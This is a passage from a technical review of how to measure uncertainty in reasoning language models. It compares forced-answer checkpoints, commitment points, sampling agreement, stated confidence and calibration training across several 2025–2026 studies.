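| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | Mathematics, logic puzzles, graduate-level science | 77–87% |
| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | gpt-oss-20b | The same | 32–57% |
| Datta and colleagues | Four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b | MMLU-Pro questions cut to four options | 35–47% |
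| Datta and colleagues | The same | Mathematics with one-token answers | 25–51% |
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B | Hard set (competition mathematics, hard MATH problems, graduate-level questions) | 54% |
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B | Mixed set (mathematics, science, logic, MMLU-Pro, code) | 64% |

In half of Qwen3.5-9B's traces, the forced answer stopped changing within the first 36% of the reasoning. Lorup also trained a version of this model, Concise-9B, mainly on the model's own shortest correct outputs. Concise-9B uses about two thirds as many tokens as the original with nearly the same accuracy, and half of its traces settled on an answer within the first 56% of the reasoning.

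All four studies find that models often write a great deal after their forced answer has settled, but the percentages aren't comparable. Min and colleagues define settling as the first match, which on any one trace can't come later than the point after which all answers match. Their definition should therefore leave the most tokens after the answer settles. But their figures are lower than Lorup's for Qwen3.5-9B, so the differences in models, questions and counting rules must outweigh the difference in definition.

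A first match can also happen by luck. On a four-option question, a model that guessed at random after each step would first match its eventual answer after four readings on average. This matters for the graduate-level science questions in Min and colleagues' tests, but much less for mathematics problems, where a lucky match is unlikely.

The studies also differ in which traces they excluded. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* dropped those where the model was already right without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes many easy questions, on which the model may have had its answer from the start. Such traces are common in Datta and colleagues' data, as the next table shows. Each range in the table covers unsmoothed results for four Qwen3 models and for gpt-oss-20b at two effort settings.

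| Task | Traces in which the forced answer never changed | Average changes per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 |
| Mathematics with one-token answers | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 |
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 |

Datta and colleagues' best-known figure is that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries. This average depends on the mix of tasks, because the model changed its answer in about 2% of traces for tool choices and 81% for mathematics problems.

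Their average shares of tokens after the last change also seem to exclude traces with no change. Their formula gives such traces a share of 100%. Qwen3-4B never changed its tool choice in 97.7% of traces, so its average over all traces would be close to 100%, but the reported figure is 41.3%. On the four-option questions, including the unchanged traces would raise the same model's figure from about 36% to roughly 73%.

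Lorup's rule has the opposite effect, because traces shorter than 3,072 tokens have no reading before the end and so count as settling only when they finish. These make up 11% of Qwen3.5-9B's traces and 23% of Concise-9B's, so some of Concise-9B's later commitment comes from the spacing of the readings.

Smoothing can matter as much as the choice of model. On AIME 2026 problems, it cut the average number of answer changes from 14.3 to 2.1 and raised the share of tokens after the last change from 16.4% to 32.9%.

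### How much does the later text matter?

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, the researchers shifted a random share of the numbers by up to 5 and forced the model to give a new answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
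|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly had more influence, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The model could still read the intact first part when the researchers changed the later numbers. When they changed the earlier numbers, however, they also removed the rest of the trace, so no later check could correct the errors. The later text also had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

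The wording of a trace gives few clues to where the boundary is. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common before and after it. Explicit conclusions tend to come well after the boundary. Lorup searched Qwen3.5-9B's hard-set traces for statements like "the answer is" and found that only 8% of the tokens came after the first such statement whose answer held to the end, while 54% came after the forced answer had settled. An evaluator who places the checkpoint just before the stated conclusion will therefore usually be measuring traces that settled much earlier.

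### Why an average curve misleads

Averages over many traces usually rise smoothly, even if no single trace does. Imagine that every trace starts with a probability of 0.30 for its eventual answer and jumps to 0.99 at a random point, with every point equally likely. At a share $u$ of the trace, a fraction $u$ of the traces have jumped, so the mean is

$$0.30(1-u) + 0.99u = 0.30 + 0.69u$$

and the standard deviation is $0.69\sqrt{u(1-u)}$.

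| Share of trace | Readings at 0.30 | Readings at 0.99 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.369 | 0.207 |
| 25% | 75% | 25% | 0.473 | 0.299 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.645 | 0.345 |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.818 | 0.299 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.921 | 0.207 |

Halfway through the traces, half the readings are 0.30 and half are 0.99, so the mean is 0.645. If every trace rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.99, every reading at the halfway point would be 0.645 and the mean curve would be the same. You therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the average alone.

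Real traces can come close to the first case. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* compared the largest one-sentence rise in each trace with the second largest. The median ratio was 4.6 across 3,119 traces. The rule for selecting traces guarantees a large total rise, but it doesn't require most of it to happen in one sentence.

The two-level picture is a simplification. In many of these traces, the model first favored one or more other answers, with an average probability of 0.69. The probabilities of wrong guesses from gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Qwen3-14B varied more and were often higher, so readings from those models are less likely to fall into two distinct groups.

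This affects the choice of checkpoint because the spread in the example is greatest at 50%, where it records only whether a trace has jumped yet. Whether that is useful depends on how the timing of the jump relates to correctness. Suppose that by the halfway point 60% of the traces with a right final answer have jumped, and 40% of those with a wrong one. The reading then has an AUROC of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.60 - 0.40}{2} = 0.60$$

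If the two shares are equal, the AUROC is 0.5, however wide the spread.

Lorup's results suggest that the timing of a model's commitment to an answer can be a weak signal of whether the answer is right. In Qwen3.5-9B's hard-set traces that finished within the token limit, 65% of the tokens came after the commitment point when the answer was right and 59% when it was wrong. The model settled on wrong answers nearly as early as on right ones, then kept checking them without changing them.

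A histogram at each checkpoint avoids the problem with averages, as does a count of readings below 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.9, and above 0.9. Another option is to align the traces at their largest rise before averaging, but this can create a step where there isn't one. Even a curve that fluctuates at random has a largest rise, and aligning many such curves at their largest rises produces a jump in their average. Comparing the largest rise with the second largest, as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* did, guards against this.

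### Early, middle and late readings

A very early reading mostly shows the model's first guess. On four-option questions, that guess was already the final answer in at least half of Datta and colleagues' traces. On math problems, the forced answer usually changed several times, and an early reading is more likely to show what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Even so, early forced answers can be surprisingly accurate. Qwen3.5-9B had the right answer on 56.7% of Lorup's hard set after about 4,000 tokens, compared with 67.6% after 16,000 and 73.2% at the 32,000-token limit. These figures include answers from traces that had already finished.

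Readings taken midway through the reasoning vary the most, because some traces have settled on an answer and others haven't. But a high or low reading can each mean more than one thing, for the reasons given in the previous section. Towards the end, most traces have settled and the probabilities saturate again.

Where these stages begin and end depends on the model. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, the jump typically came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. A checkpoint at 30% would usually come after the jump in the gemma model and before it in gpt-oss-20b. The timing also varies with reasoning effort. On Datta and colleagues' mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b produced 39.5% of its tokens after the last change at high effort, and 25.4% at medium effort.

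Difficulty also affects when the stages occur, though the studies disagree about how much. Qwen3.5-9B settled relatively later on Lorup's hard set than on the mixed set, and *Reasoning Theater* found that final answers were predictable much earlier on easy questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* concludes that the model family matters more than difficulty. This may be partly because it left out questions the model could answer without reasoning, which narrowed the range of difficulty.

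Training can move the commitment point as a fraction of the trace without moving it much in tokens. The table gives Lorup's averages over both question sets.

| Model | Tokens before commitment | Tokens after commitment | Halfway point of the average trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5,137 | 7,506 | 6,322 |
| Concise-9B | 4,538 | 3,692 | 4,115 |

Concise-9B settled on an answer only about 600 tokens sooner than Qwen3.5-9B, but it wrote half as much afterwards. At the halfway mark, most of Qwen3.5-9B's traces have settled, while most of Concise-9B's haven't. Readings taken at that point would probably make Concise-9B look less confident, mainly because it does less checking after settling.

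### Percentages, token counts and commitment points

Percentages require the finished trace, so they are best for describing how one model's readings develop over completed traces. They are risky for comparing models or prompts, because a change in length alone can move the 50% point to a different stage of the reasoning, as the Concise-9B example shows. A prompt that asks the model to double-check its work could move the point in the opposite direction by lengthening the part after commitment. Even within one model, hard questions tend to have longer traces, so the halfway reading comes after more reasoning. This could hide some of the difference in difficulty that the evaluator wants to detect.

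Checkpoints at fixed token counts suit decisions made while the model is reasoning, but the number of traces already finished by then can differ greatly between models and tasks. The table shows how many of Lorup's traces had ended by about 8,000 tokens, calculated from the counts in each length group.

| Questions | Qwen3.5-9B finished | Concise-9B finished |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (279) | 2% | 14% |
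| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions (600) | 32% | 60% |
| Hard MATH problems (397) | 49% | 75% |
| MMLU-Pro (5,432) | 57% | 81% |

At this point, readings from unfinished MMLU-Pro traces would cover 43% of the questions for Qwen3.5-9B and 19% for Concise-9B. The unfinished questions are also harder. Qwen3.5-9B's final answers were right on about 90% of the questions it had finished by then and 74% of the others.

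If an evaluator carries forward the last readings from finished traces, saturated values can dominate the comparison, as in the stopped-runs study. The evaluator can instead compare only the questions that were unfinished under both conditions. The result then applies only to those questions, and the evaluator should report how many there were.

Even within one dataset, the same token count can fall at very different stages of different traces. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 306 tokens when the model went directly to its final answer and 688 when it first favored another answer with high confidence. A cut at 300 tokens would come near the end of a typical trace of the first kind, but less than halfway through a typical trace of the second.

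The last option is to place the checkpoint relative to commitment, for example one sentence before the largest rise in confidence. This is useful for studying how answers form, as in the test with altered numbers. Researchers can't use it to show that early readings predict the outcome, because they need the later readings to find the point. Confidence will also always be lower just before the largest rise than just after it, because the point was chosen that way.

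In Lorup's stopping experiment, Qwen3.5-9B would keep all its answers and use 44% of the tokens if every hard-set trace stopped at its commitment point, which can be identified only in hindsight. A rule that stopped when three successive forced answers agreed used 45% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, because the model would later have changed many of those answers.

An evaluator with access to the activations can estimate the commitment point during the run. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* trained probes to recognize when a model had reached its final answer. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, cutting the reasoning at fixed percentages reduced accuracy from 80% to as little as 57%. Stopping at the probe's first signal kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens.

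The probes signalled too soon in up to 21% of Qwen3-14B's traces on tasks outside the training data. They are also poorly suited to graded confidence readings, because even a perfect probe stops the trace just after the jump, when the answer's probability is already close to its final value.

Early-stopping methods use similar readings to save tokens. They aim to stop once further reasoning won't improve the answer, whereas an evaluator may want a reading from before the model is certain. Min and colleagues' method waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself, then checks that the trial answer is confident and stable. It saved 26.2% of the tokens on average with about the same accuracy. Their tests of simpler rules also give evaluators reason for caution. The answer was wrong 44% of the time when they stopped at the first trial answer with a confidence above 0.95, and 64% of the time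 when they stopped after three identical trial answers. If the model had continued, it would have corrected about 42% and 55% of these errors, respectively.

### A procedure for choosing the checkpoint

The evaluator can choose a checkpoint by running a pilot on questions that won't appear in the main comparison. One completed trace per question is enough to test many points, such as 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% of the trace, or several token counts if the readings must be taken while the model is still reasoning. At each point, the evaluator records the spread of the probabilities, the valid-option mass, the share of finished traces and how well the readings separate right final answers from wrong ones. The invented results below show what a pilot might find.

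| Checkpoint | Standard deviation | AUROC for the final answer | Readings above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.66 | 2% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.71 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.58 | 93% |

The 25% checkpoint is better than the 50% checkpoint for finding doubtful answers. Its readings rank the answers best, and their spread is wide enough to be useful, although the spread is widest at 50%.

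The highest AUROC in a pilot usually overstates that checkpoint's true AUROC. If nine checkpoints all had a true AUROC of 0.65, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.04, the best of them would score about 0.71 on average. Readings from the same traces are correlated, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it. The evaluator should measure the chosen checkpoint's AUROC again on new questions.

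The evaluator has to fix the checkpoint, the closing suffix and the treatment of finished traces before the main comparison begins. Otherwise the evaluator could try several checkpoints and report the one that shows an effect. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 37%. A new model, effort setting or type of task needs its own pilot, because each can move the commitment point. When two models need different checkpoints, comparing their whole curves is safer than comparing a single reading from each.

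The published results should include the readings at every checkpoint, as both histograms and averages, and the number of traces that had finished by each token count. Readers can then check whether an effect at the chosen checkpoint also appears at neighboring ones, and whether it comes from a change in the probabilities or from traces that settled sooner.

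## When are other measures of uncertainty better?

Checkpoint readings need the raw trace, the option probabilities and a pilot for each new model. An evaluator who lacks these, or who only wants to know which answers to distrust, can run the model several times, make it answer without reasoning, or ask it how sure it is.

### Running the model several times

Agreement across samples is the share of separate, complete runs on a question that give the most common answer. It works with closed models because it needs no token probabilities. Each run has its own trace, so the share reflects disagreement between traces, which a single full-trace reading can't show.

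Welch and colleagues measured agreement over ten runs in the vision-language models described earlier. The table gives the rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column is for the probability of an answer that the model gives without reasoning.

| Dataset | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, prompted reasoning | Agreement, reasoning-trained model | Answer probability, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
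| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 | 0.432 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 | 0.450 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 | 0.525 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 | 0.710 |

On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model's answer probability was nearly useless for ranking its answers, with a rejection ratio of only 0.011, while agreement among sampled answers ranked them well. Without reasoning, agreement did worse than answer probability on all four datasets, probably because ten direct answers are only ten random draws from a distribution that the model's answer probabilities give in full.

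The pet pictures are an exception. Prompted reasoning made agreement a worse guide there for all four models that Welch and colleagues tested, but it improved the ranking for every model on the other three datasets. This may be because mistakes about a breed come from misreading the picture, and a model that misreads it the same way in every run will give the same wrong answer each time. Calibration improved for every model on all four datasets, including the pet pictures, so an evaluator who checked only calibration would have missed the problem.

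Ten runs give an even rougher estimate than the 20 continuations discussed earlier. The table shows the standard error for several true shares and how often all ten runs would give the most common answer.

| True share of the most common answer | Standard error | Chance that all ten runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.145 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.069 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 90% |

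If ten runs all give the same answer, that is compatible with a true share of runs giving that answer as low as 0.74, compared with 0.86 for 20 matching runs. Using only ten runs also leaves many questions tied at the top of the ranking. When agreement is low, it is biased upwards because the evaluator picks the most common answer after seeing the results. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common answer in ten runs has an average share of 0.62.

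The main drawback is the compute required. Ten of the reasoning-trained model's MathVista traces total about 13,700 tokens per question. The traces are independent, so they can run in parallel, and Welch and colleagues report that the ranking gets worse only gradually with fewer runs.

Measuring uncertainty by agreement also assumes that a question has one right answer. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, gave models tasks with many right answers, such as listing every course timetable that avoids conflicts. Two runs can then give different timetables without either being wrong. When they pooled the answers from 32 runs of Qwen3-8B and weighted each by how often it appeared, the share of valid timetables found rose from 10.0% to 49.6%, but the calibration error fell only from 77.2% to 64.3%.

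### Skipping the reasoning

Measuring a model's answer probabilities before it reasons takes one pass through the network and has no sampling noise. These probabilities can also take intermediate values if training hasn't saturated them. However, they describe a model that hasn't worked on the problem, so their usefulness depends on how much the answer depends on reasoning.

Reasoning makes little difference to accuracy on the pet pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 79.3% of the time when it answered directly, slightly more often than with either kind of reasoning. Its answer probability also ranked those direct answers well, so an evaluator has little reason to use another measure for such a task. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model is much more accurate, and the evaluator can't identify that model's wrong answers from knowing which direct answers are doubtful.

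The rejection ratio hides this difference because it largely removes the effect of accuracy. Welch and colleagues also report a measure that keeps that effect, the chance that an answer is both wrong and accepted, averaged over all thresholds. On MathVista, this was 0.143 for direct answers ranked by probability and 0.038 for the reasoning-trained model ranked by agreement. The order was reversed on the pet pictures, at 0.056 for direct answers and 0.096 for agreement.

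Podolak and Verma also found that an uncertainty measure can rank answers well even when most of them are wrong. They calculated semantic entropy from ten of DeepSeek R1-32B's direct answers to each question. The entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, but the most common answer was right only 37% of the time. When the model instead used about the same number of tokens to reason before giving one answer, it was right 55% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72. Choosing by AUROC alone would favor the method that makes more mistakes.

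A no-reasoning probability also isn't the model's chance of solving the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence before thinking that the model can solve the question from confidence afterwards that its answer is right. A probability of 0.30 for the leading option before reasoning is neither of these. The model may solve the question easily once it can write out the steps, as in the earlier arithmetic example.

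The no-reasoning probability is a good measure of the model's first inclination. If a hint in the prompt raises the no-reasoning probability of B from 0.40 to 0.55, the hint has influenced the model before any reasoning. This doesn't show whether the influence lasts through the reasoning trace.

### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

Stated confidence, which the model writes in its output, adds only a few tokens to a run and works through any interface. Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning makes stated confidence more trustworthy, but a third found that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident.

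*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. Each model placed its confidence in one of ten bands. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on all three measures used: expected calibration error, Brier score and AUROC. They did so even on factual questions where they were no more accurate, so better answers can't explain the whole improvement.

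The count may be unreliable because the results printed for QwQ-32B and for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode are identical to three decimals on all six sets, which looks like a copying error. This matters because only the Qwen3 pair used the same weights for both sides of the comparison.

A separate test of one model avoids that problem. Yoon and colleagues compared the confidence R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stated when stopped before reasoning with the confidence it stated after a full trace. They then edited the traces to see which parts mattered. The results are for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

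| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |
| Full | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |

Removing the alternatives undid the gain in calibration and about half the gain in ranking. Oddly, removing the hedging phrases (third row) made calibration worse but ranking better. The model then almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and its answers were usually right at 95% and usually wrong at 65%.

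Yoon and colleagues also measured stated confidence at every tenth of the trace. In the reasoning models, calibration mostly improved steadily as the trace got longer, whereas answer-option probabilities tend to saturate towards the end. A plausible explanation is that a written percentage can reflect the alternatives the model considered earlier, while the answer letter only has to match the conclusion.

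Podolak and Verma reached a similar result on 270 open-ended questions. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56 without reasoning, which is close to chance, and peaked at 0.88 with long forced reasoning. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, although accuracy barely changed. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the traces and tried to reconstruct the answer and the uncertainty. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, its score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the original model's confidence.

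Podolak and Verma's experiment supports the claim that the model can't *report* much uncertainty without reasoning. It doesn't establish their stronger conclusion, that the model has no internal signal of its uncertainty and has to write out the alternatives first. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues from a model's internal states that the signal already exists in the pretrained model, and that training helps the model put it into words more accurately.

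In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, and found that the models' stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. They then ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, going from low to high effort raised the calibration error by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

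When every answer is wrong, the expected calibration error is the average confidence, so the result means that o3-mini became 7 points more confident in mistakes it kept making. That is a danger for anyone who accepts answers when confidence is above a fixed threshold. It doesn't show that confidence became worse at separating right from wrong answers, because confidence in the right answers could have risen more. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC or another ranking measure.

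Their overall results are less negative than the finding about wrong answers, because more effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose slightly but calibration error rose much more. Part of this pattern follows from how calibration error is defined. An overconfident model's calibration error falls whenever its accuracy rises and its confidence stays the same, as in the reinforcement-learning results described earlier.

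The studies also made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues and Podolak and Verma mainly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, in open models. Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less, in commercial models that reasoned at every setting. Both results could therefore hold. Yoon and colleagues, whose main results were favorable, also found that calibration didn't necessarily improve when they forced models to continue after a complete trace by adding "Wait".

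Work from 2026 supports the idea that reasoning often helps, but not on every task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence and the chance of being right had an average correlation of 0.94 in five reasoning models and 0.48 in the other models. An overconfident model can still have a high correlation. For example, a model that states 90%, 95% and 100% when the true chances are 40%, 50% and 60% has a correlation of 1. The study also found that models were more overconfident on harder tasks.

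Guan and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its list of solutions for the timetables and for a similar task with sets of numbers. Models with long reasoning were less overconfident than those with short reasoning, and their calibration error was at least 18 points lower. The open models still had calibration errors above 56%.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) comes closest to settling the question for recent models because it measures both calibration and ranking. In its experiments, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence before and after solving each problem. Confidence often became more accurate after solving, but on logic problems Claude's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. On those problems, reasoning made Claude's stated confidence both too high and worse at identifying mistakes.

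The wording of the question matters too. Welch and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was right, instead of asking for a percentage, and read the probability of "yes". Prompted reasoning improved the ranking in only six of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Because the model gives its one-word verdict after reasoning, the verdict's probability could saturate in the same way as an answer letter's.

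Stated confidence may not work on a new task, but checking it takes only a few hundred labelled questions. Having a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the finished trace may also help. In tests by Mei and colleagues, this improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Training the model to give graded probabilities

Developers can also try to prevent saturation through training. Yaldiz and colleagues train the trace with ordinary reinforcement learning but use a separate loss for the answer token. This loss pushes the token's probability towards 1 if the answer is right, and pushes all the options towards equal probability if it's wrong. They chose equal probabilities because pushing the wrong option any lower could make the model switch to an answer that contradicts its trace.

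The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, in that order. The models were trained only on examples from CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation.

| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the added loss | Supervised fine-tuning, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 24.4 / 17.0 / 14.8 | 16.0 / 12.9 / 10.6 | 7.4 / 8.8 / 6.0 |
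| OpenBookQA | 11.5 / 6.7 / 4.9 | 5.3 / 1.9 / 1.8 | 4.6 / 4.8 / 4.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12.2 / 11.0 / 10.7 | 8.7 / 7.1 / 7.1 | 3.5 / 5.3 / 3.9 |
| XSTest | 20.2 / 12.2 / 13.5 | 15.5 / 8.9 / 6.4 | 11.9 / 8.3 / 6.8 |

The added loss reduced the error in all twelve cases, and accuracy stayed within three points of ordinary reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning was still better calibrated in nine of the twelve, although it was usually less accurate.

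Some overconfidence is built into the method. Suppose that, after a certain kind of trace, the model's answer is right with probability $a$, and there are $K$ options. The loss is lowest when the answer's probability equals its average target, which is 1 when the answer is right and $1/K$ when it's wrong:

$$p = a + \frac{1-a}{K}$$

An answer that is right 70% of the time would get 0.85 with two options and 0.76 with five. On the two-option moderation task, where the models were right 88% to 90% of the time, this inflation alone would cause a calibration error of 5 to 6 points, not far below the 7 to 9 points measured. The formula preserves the order of answers for a fixed number of options, so an evaluator could correct for it. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report whether the new probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones.

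*Beyond Outcome Rewards* avoids the built-in bias and does test the ranking. Its method, Post-Rationale Distribution Optimization, samples four short pieces of reasoning per question and reads the option probabilities after each. If $u_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $c$ is the correct option, the training objective rewards

$$2u_c - \sum_i u_i^2$$

On average, this reward is highest when the probabilities equal the true chances. The method scores each reading separately because scoring their average would also reward disagreement between traces, which cannot be measured when the model runs only once. A penalty keeps the reasoning close to that of the original model.

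On MMLU-Pro, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave 60.6% to 68.5% of their wrong answers a probability of at least 0.99. With the new method, that share was 0.3% to 1.2%. When a 20% error rate was allowed among the answers given, the new method let models answer 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points more of the questions, depending on the model. This gain assumes the best possible threshold, chosen with the answer key. All the models compared had already received a fitted temperature, so the gain came from a better ranking of the answers.

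In one control, the researchers dropped the squared term and rewarded only $2u_c - 1$, which makes the objective equivalent to a reward for correctness. The probabilities again tended to saturate, which is direct evidence for the earlier argument that rewarding correctness pushes probabilities towards 1.

The method lowers accuracy on some tasks, including by 2.7 percentage points when Qwen3-0.6B judged whether proposed answers to arithmetic problems were right, although the new training improved the ranking there. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and in the main tests on MMLU-Pro they wrote at most 256 tokens of reasoning.

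Developers can train stated confidence with a similar reward. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, a model that states confidence $p$ gets a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $a$, the expected reward is $2ap - p^2$, which is highest at $p = a$. After this training, the model stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong.

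Other attempts at calibration training have run into the problem that Yaldiz and colleagues found with option probabilities, which is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this to models initially stating only a narrow range of confidence values, so it fine-tunes them on a wider range before reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that, even after calibration training, models stated the same few values for right and wrong answers. It replaces the written number with a confidence reading that training can adjust directly.

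Training a model to give graded probabilities doesn't help an evaluator who has to measure the model as it is. Training changes the weights, so the probabilities come from a different model, which may reason, answer and respond to hints differently. A developer can deploy the retrained model, but an auditor who retrains a model is no longer testing the one people use. Auditors usually can't retrain closed models anyway.

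### Matching the measure to the purpose

Abstention requires a score that ranks the model's final answers, and agreement across samples is the best-supported choice on tasks where reasoning helps. To study an intervention, such as a hint, the evaluator should track the share of runs that give one answer chosen in advance rather than agreement, which can miss a change. If the hint lowers the share of runs that answer A from 60% to 40%, and the rest answer B, agreement is 60% both times.

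Small effects on the share of traces that reach a given answer take many runs to detect. In the earlier example, a hint raised the share concluding A from 70% to 79%. For this difference to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs about 190 runs with the hint and 190 without. These runs can be spread over several questions if the effect is similar on each. Log-odds measured without reasoning or at an early checkpoint can reveal smaller effects, but those effects may disappear by the end of the trace.

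The costs in the table assume traces of 8,000 tokens.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Agreement over ten runs | 80,000 tokens per question |
| Abstention on a small budget | Stated confidence, checked first on labelled questions | One run and a few extra tokens per question |
| Small effect of an intervention on early preferences | Log-odds without reasoning or at an early checkpoint, with and without the intervention | One pass per condition without reasoning; otherwise one partial trace per condition, repeated to average out differences between traces |
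| Small effect of an intervention on final answers | Share of full runs that give one fixed option, with and without the intervention | About 3 million tokens in the example above |
| The model's first inclination | Option probabilities without reasoning | One pass per question, with no trace |
| The course of a decision | Forced answers at several checkpoints | One trace and about 200 extra tokens for ten readings |
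| Where the trace was heading at each point | Sampled continuations | About 800,000 tokens for 20 continuations at each of ten checkpoints |
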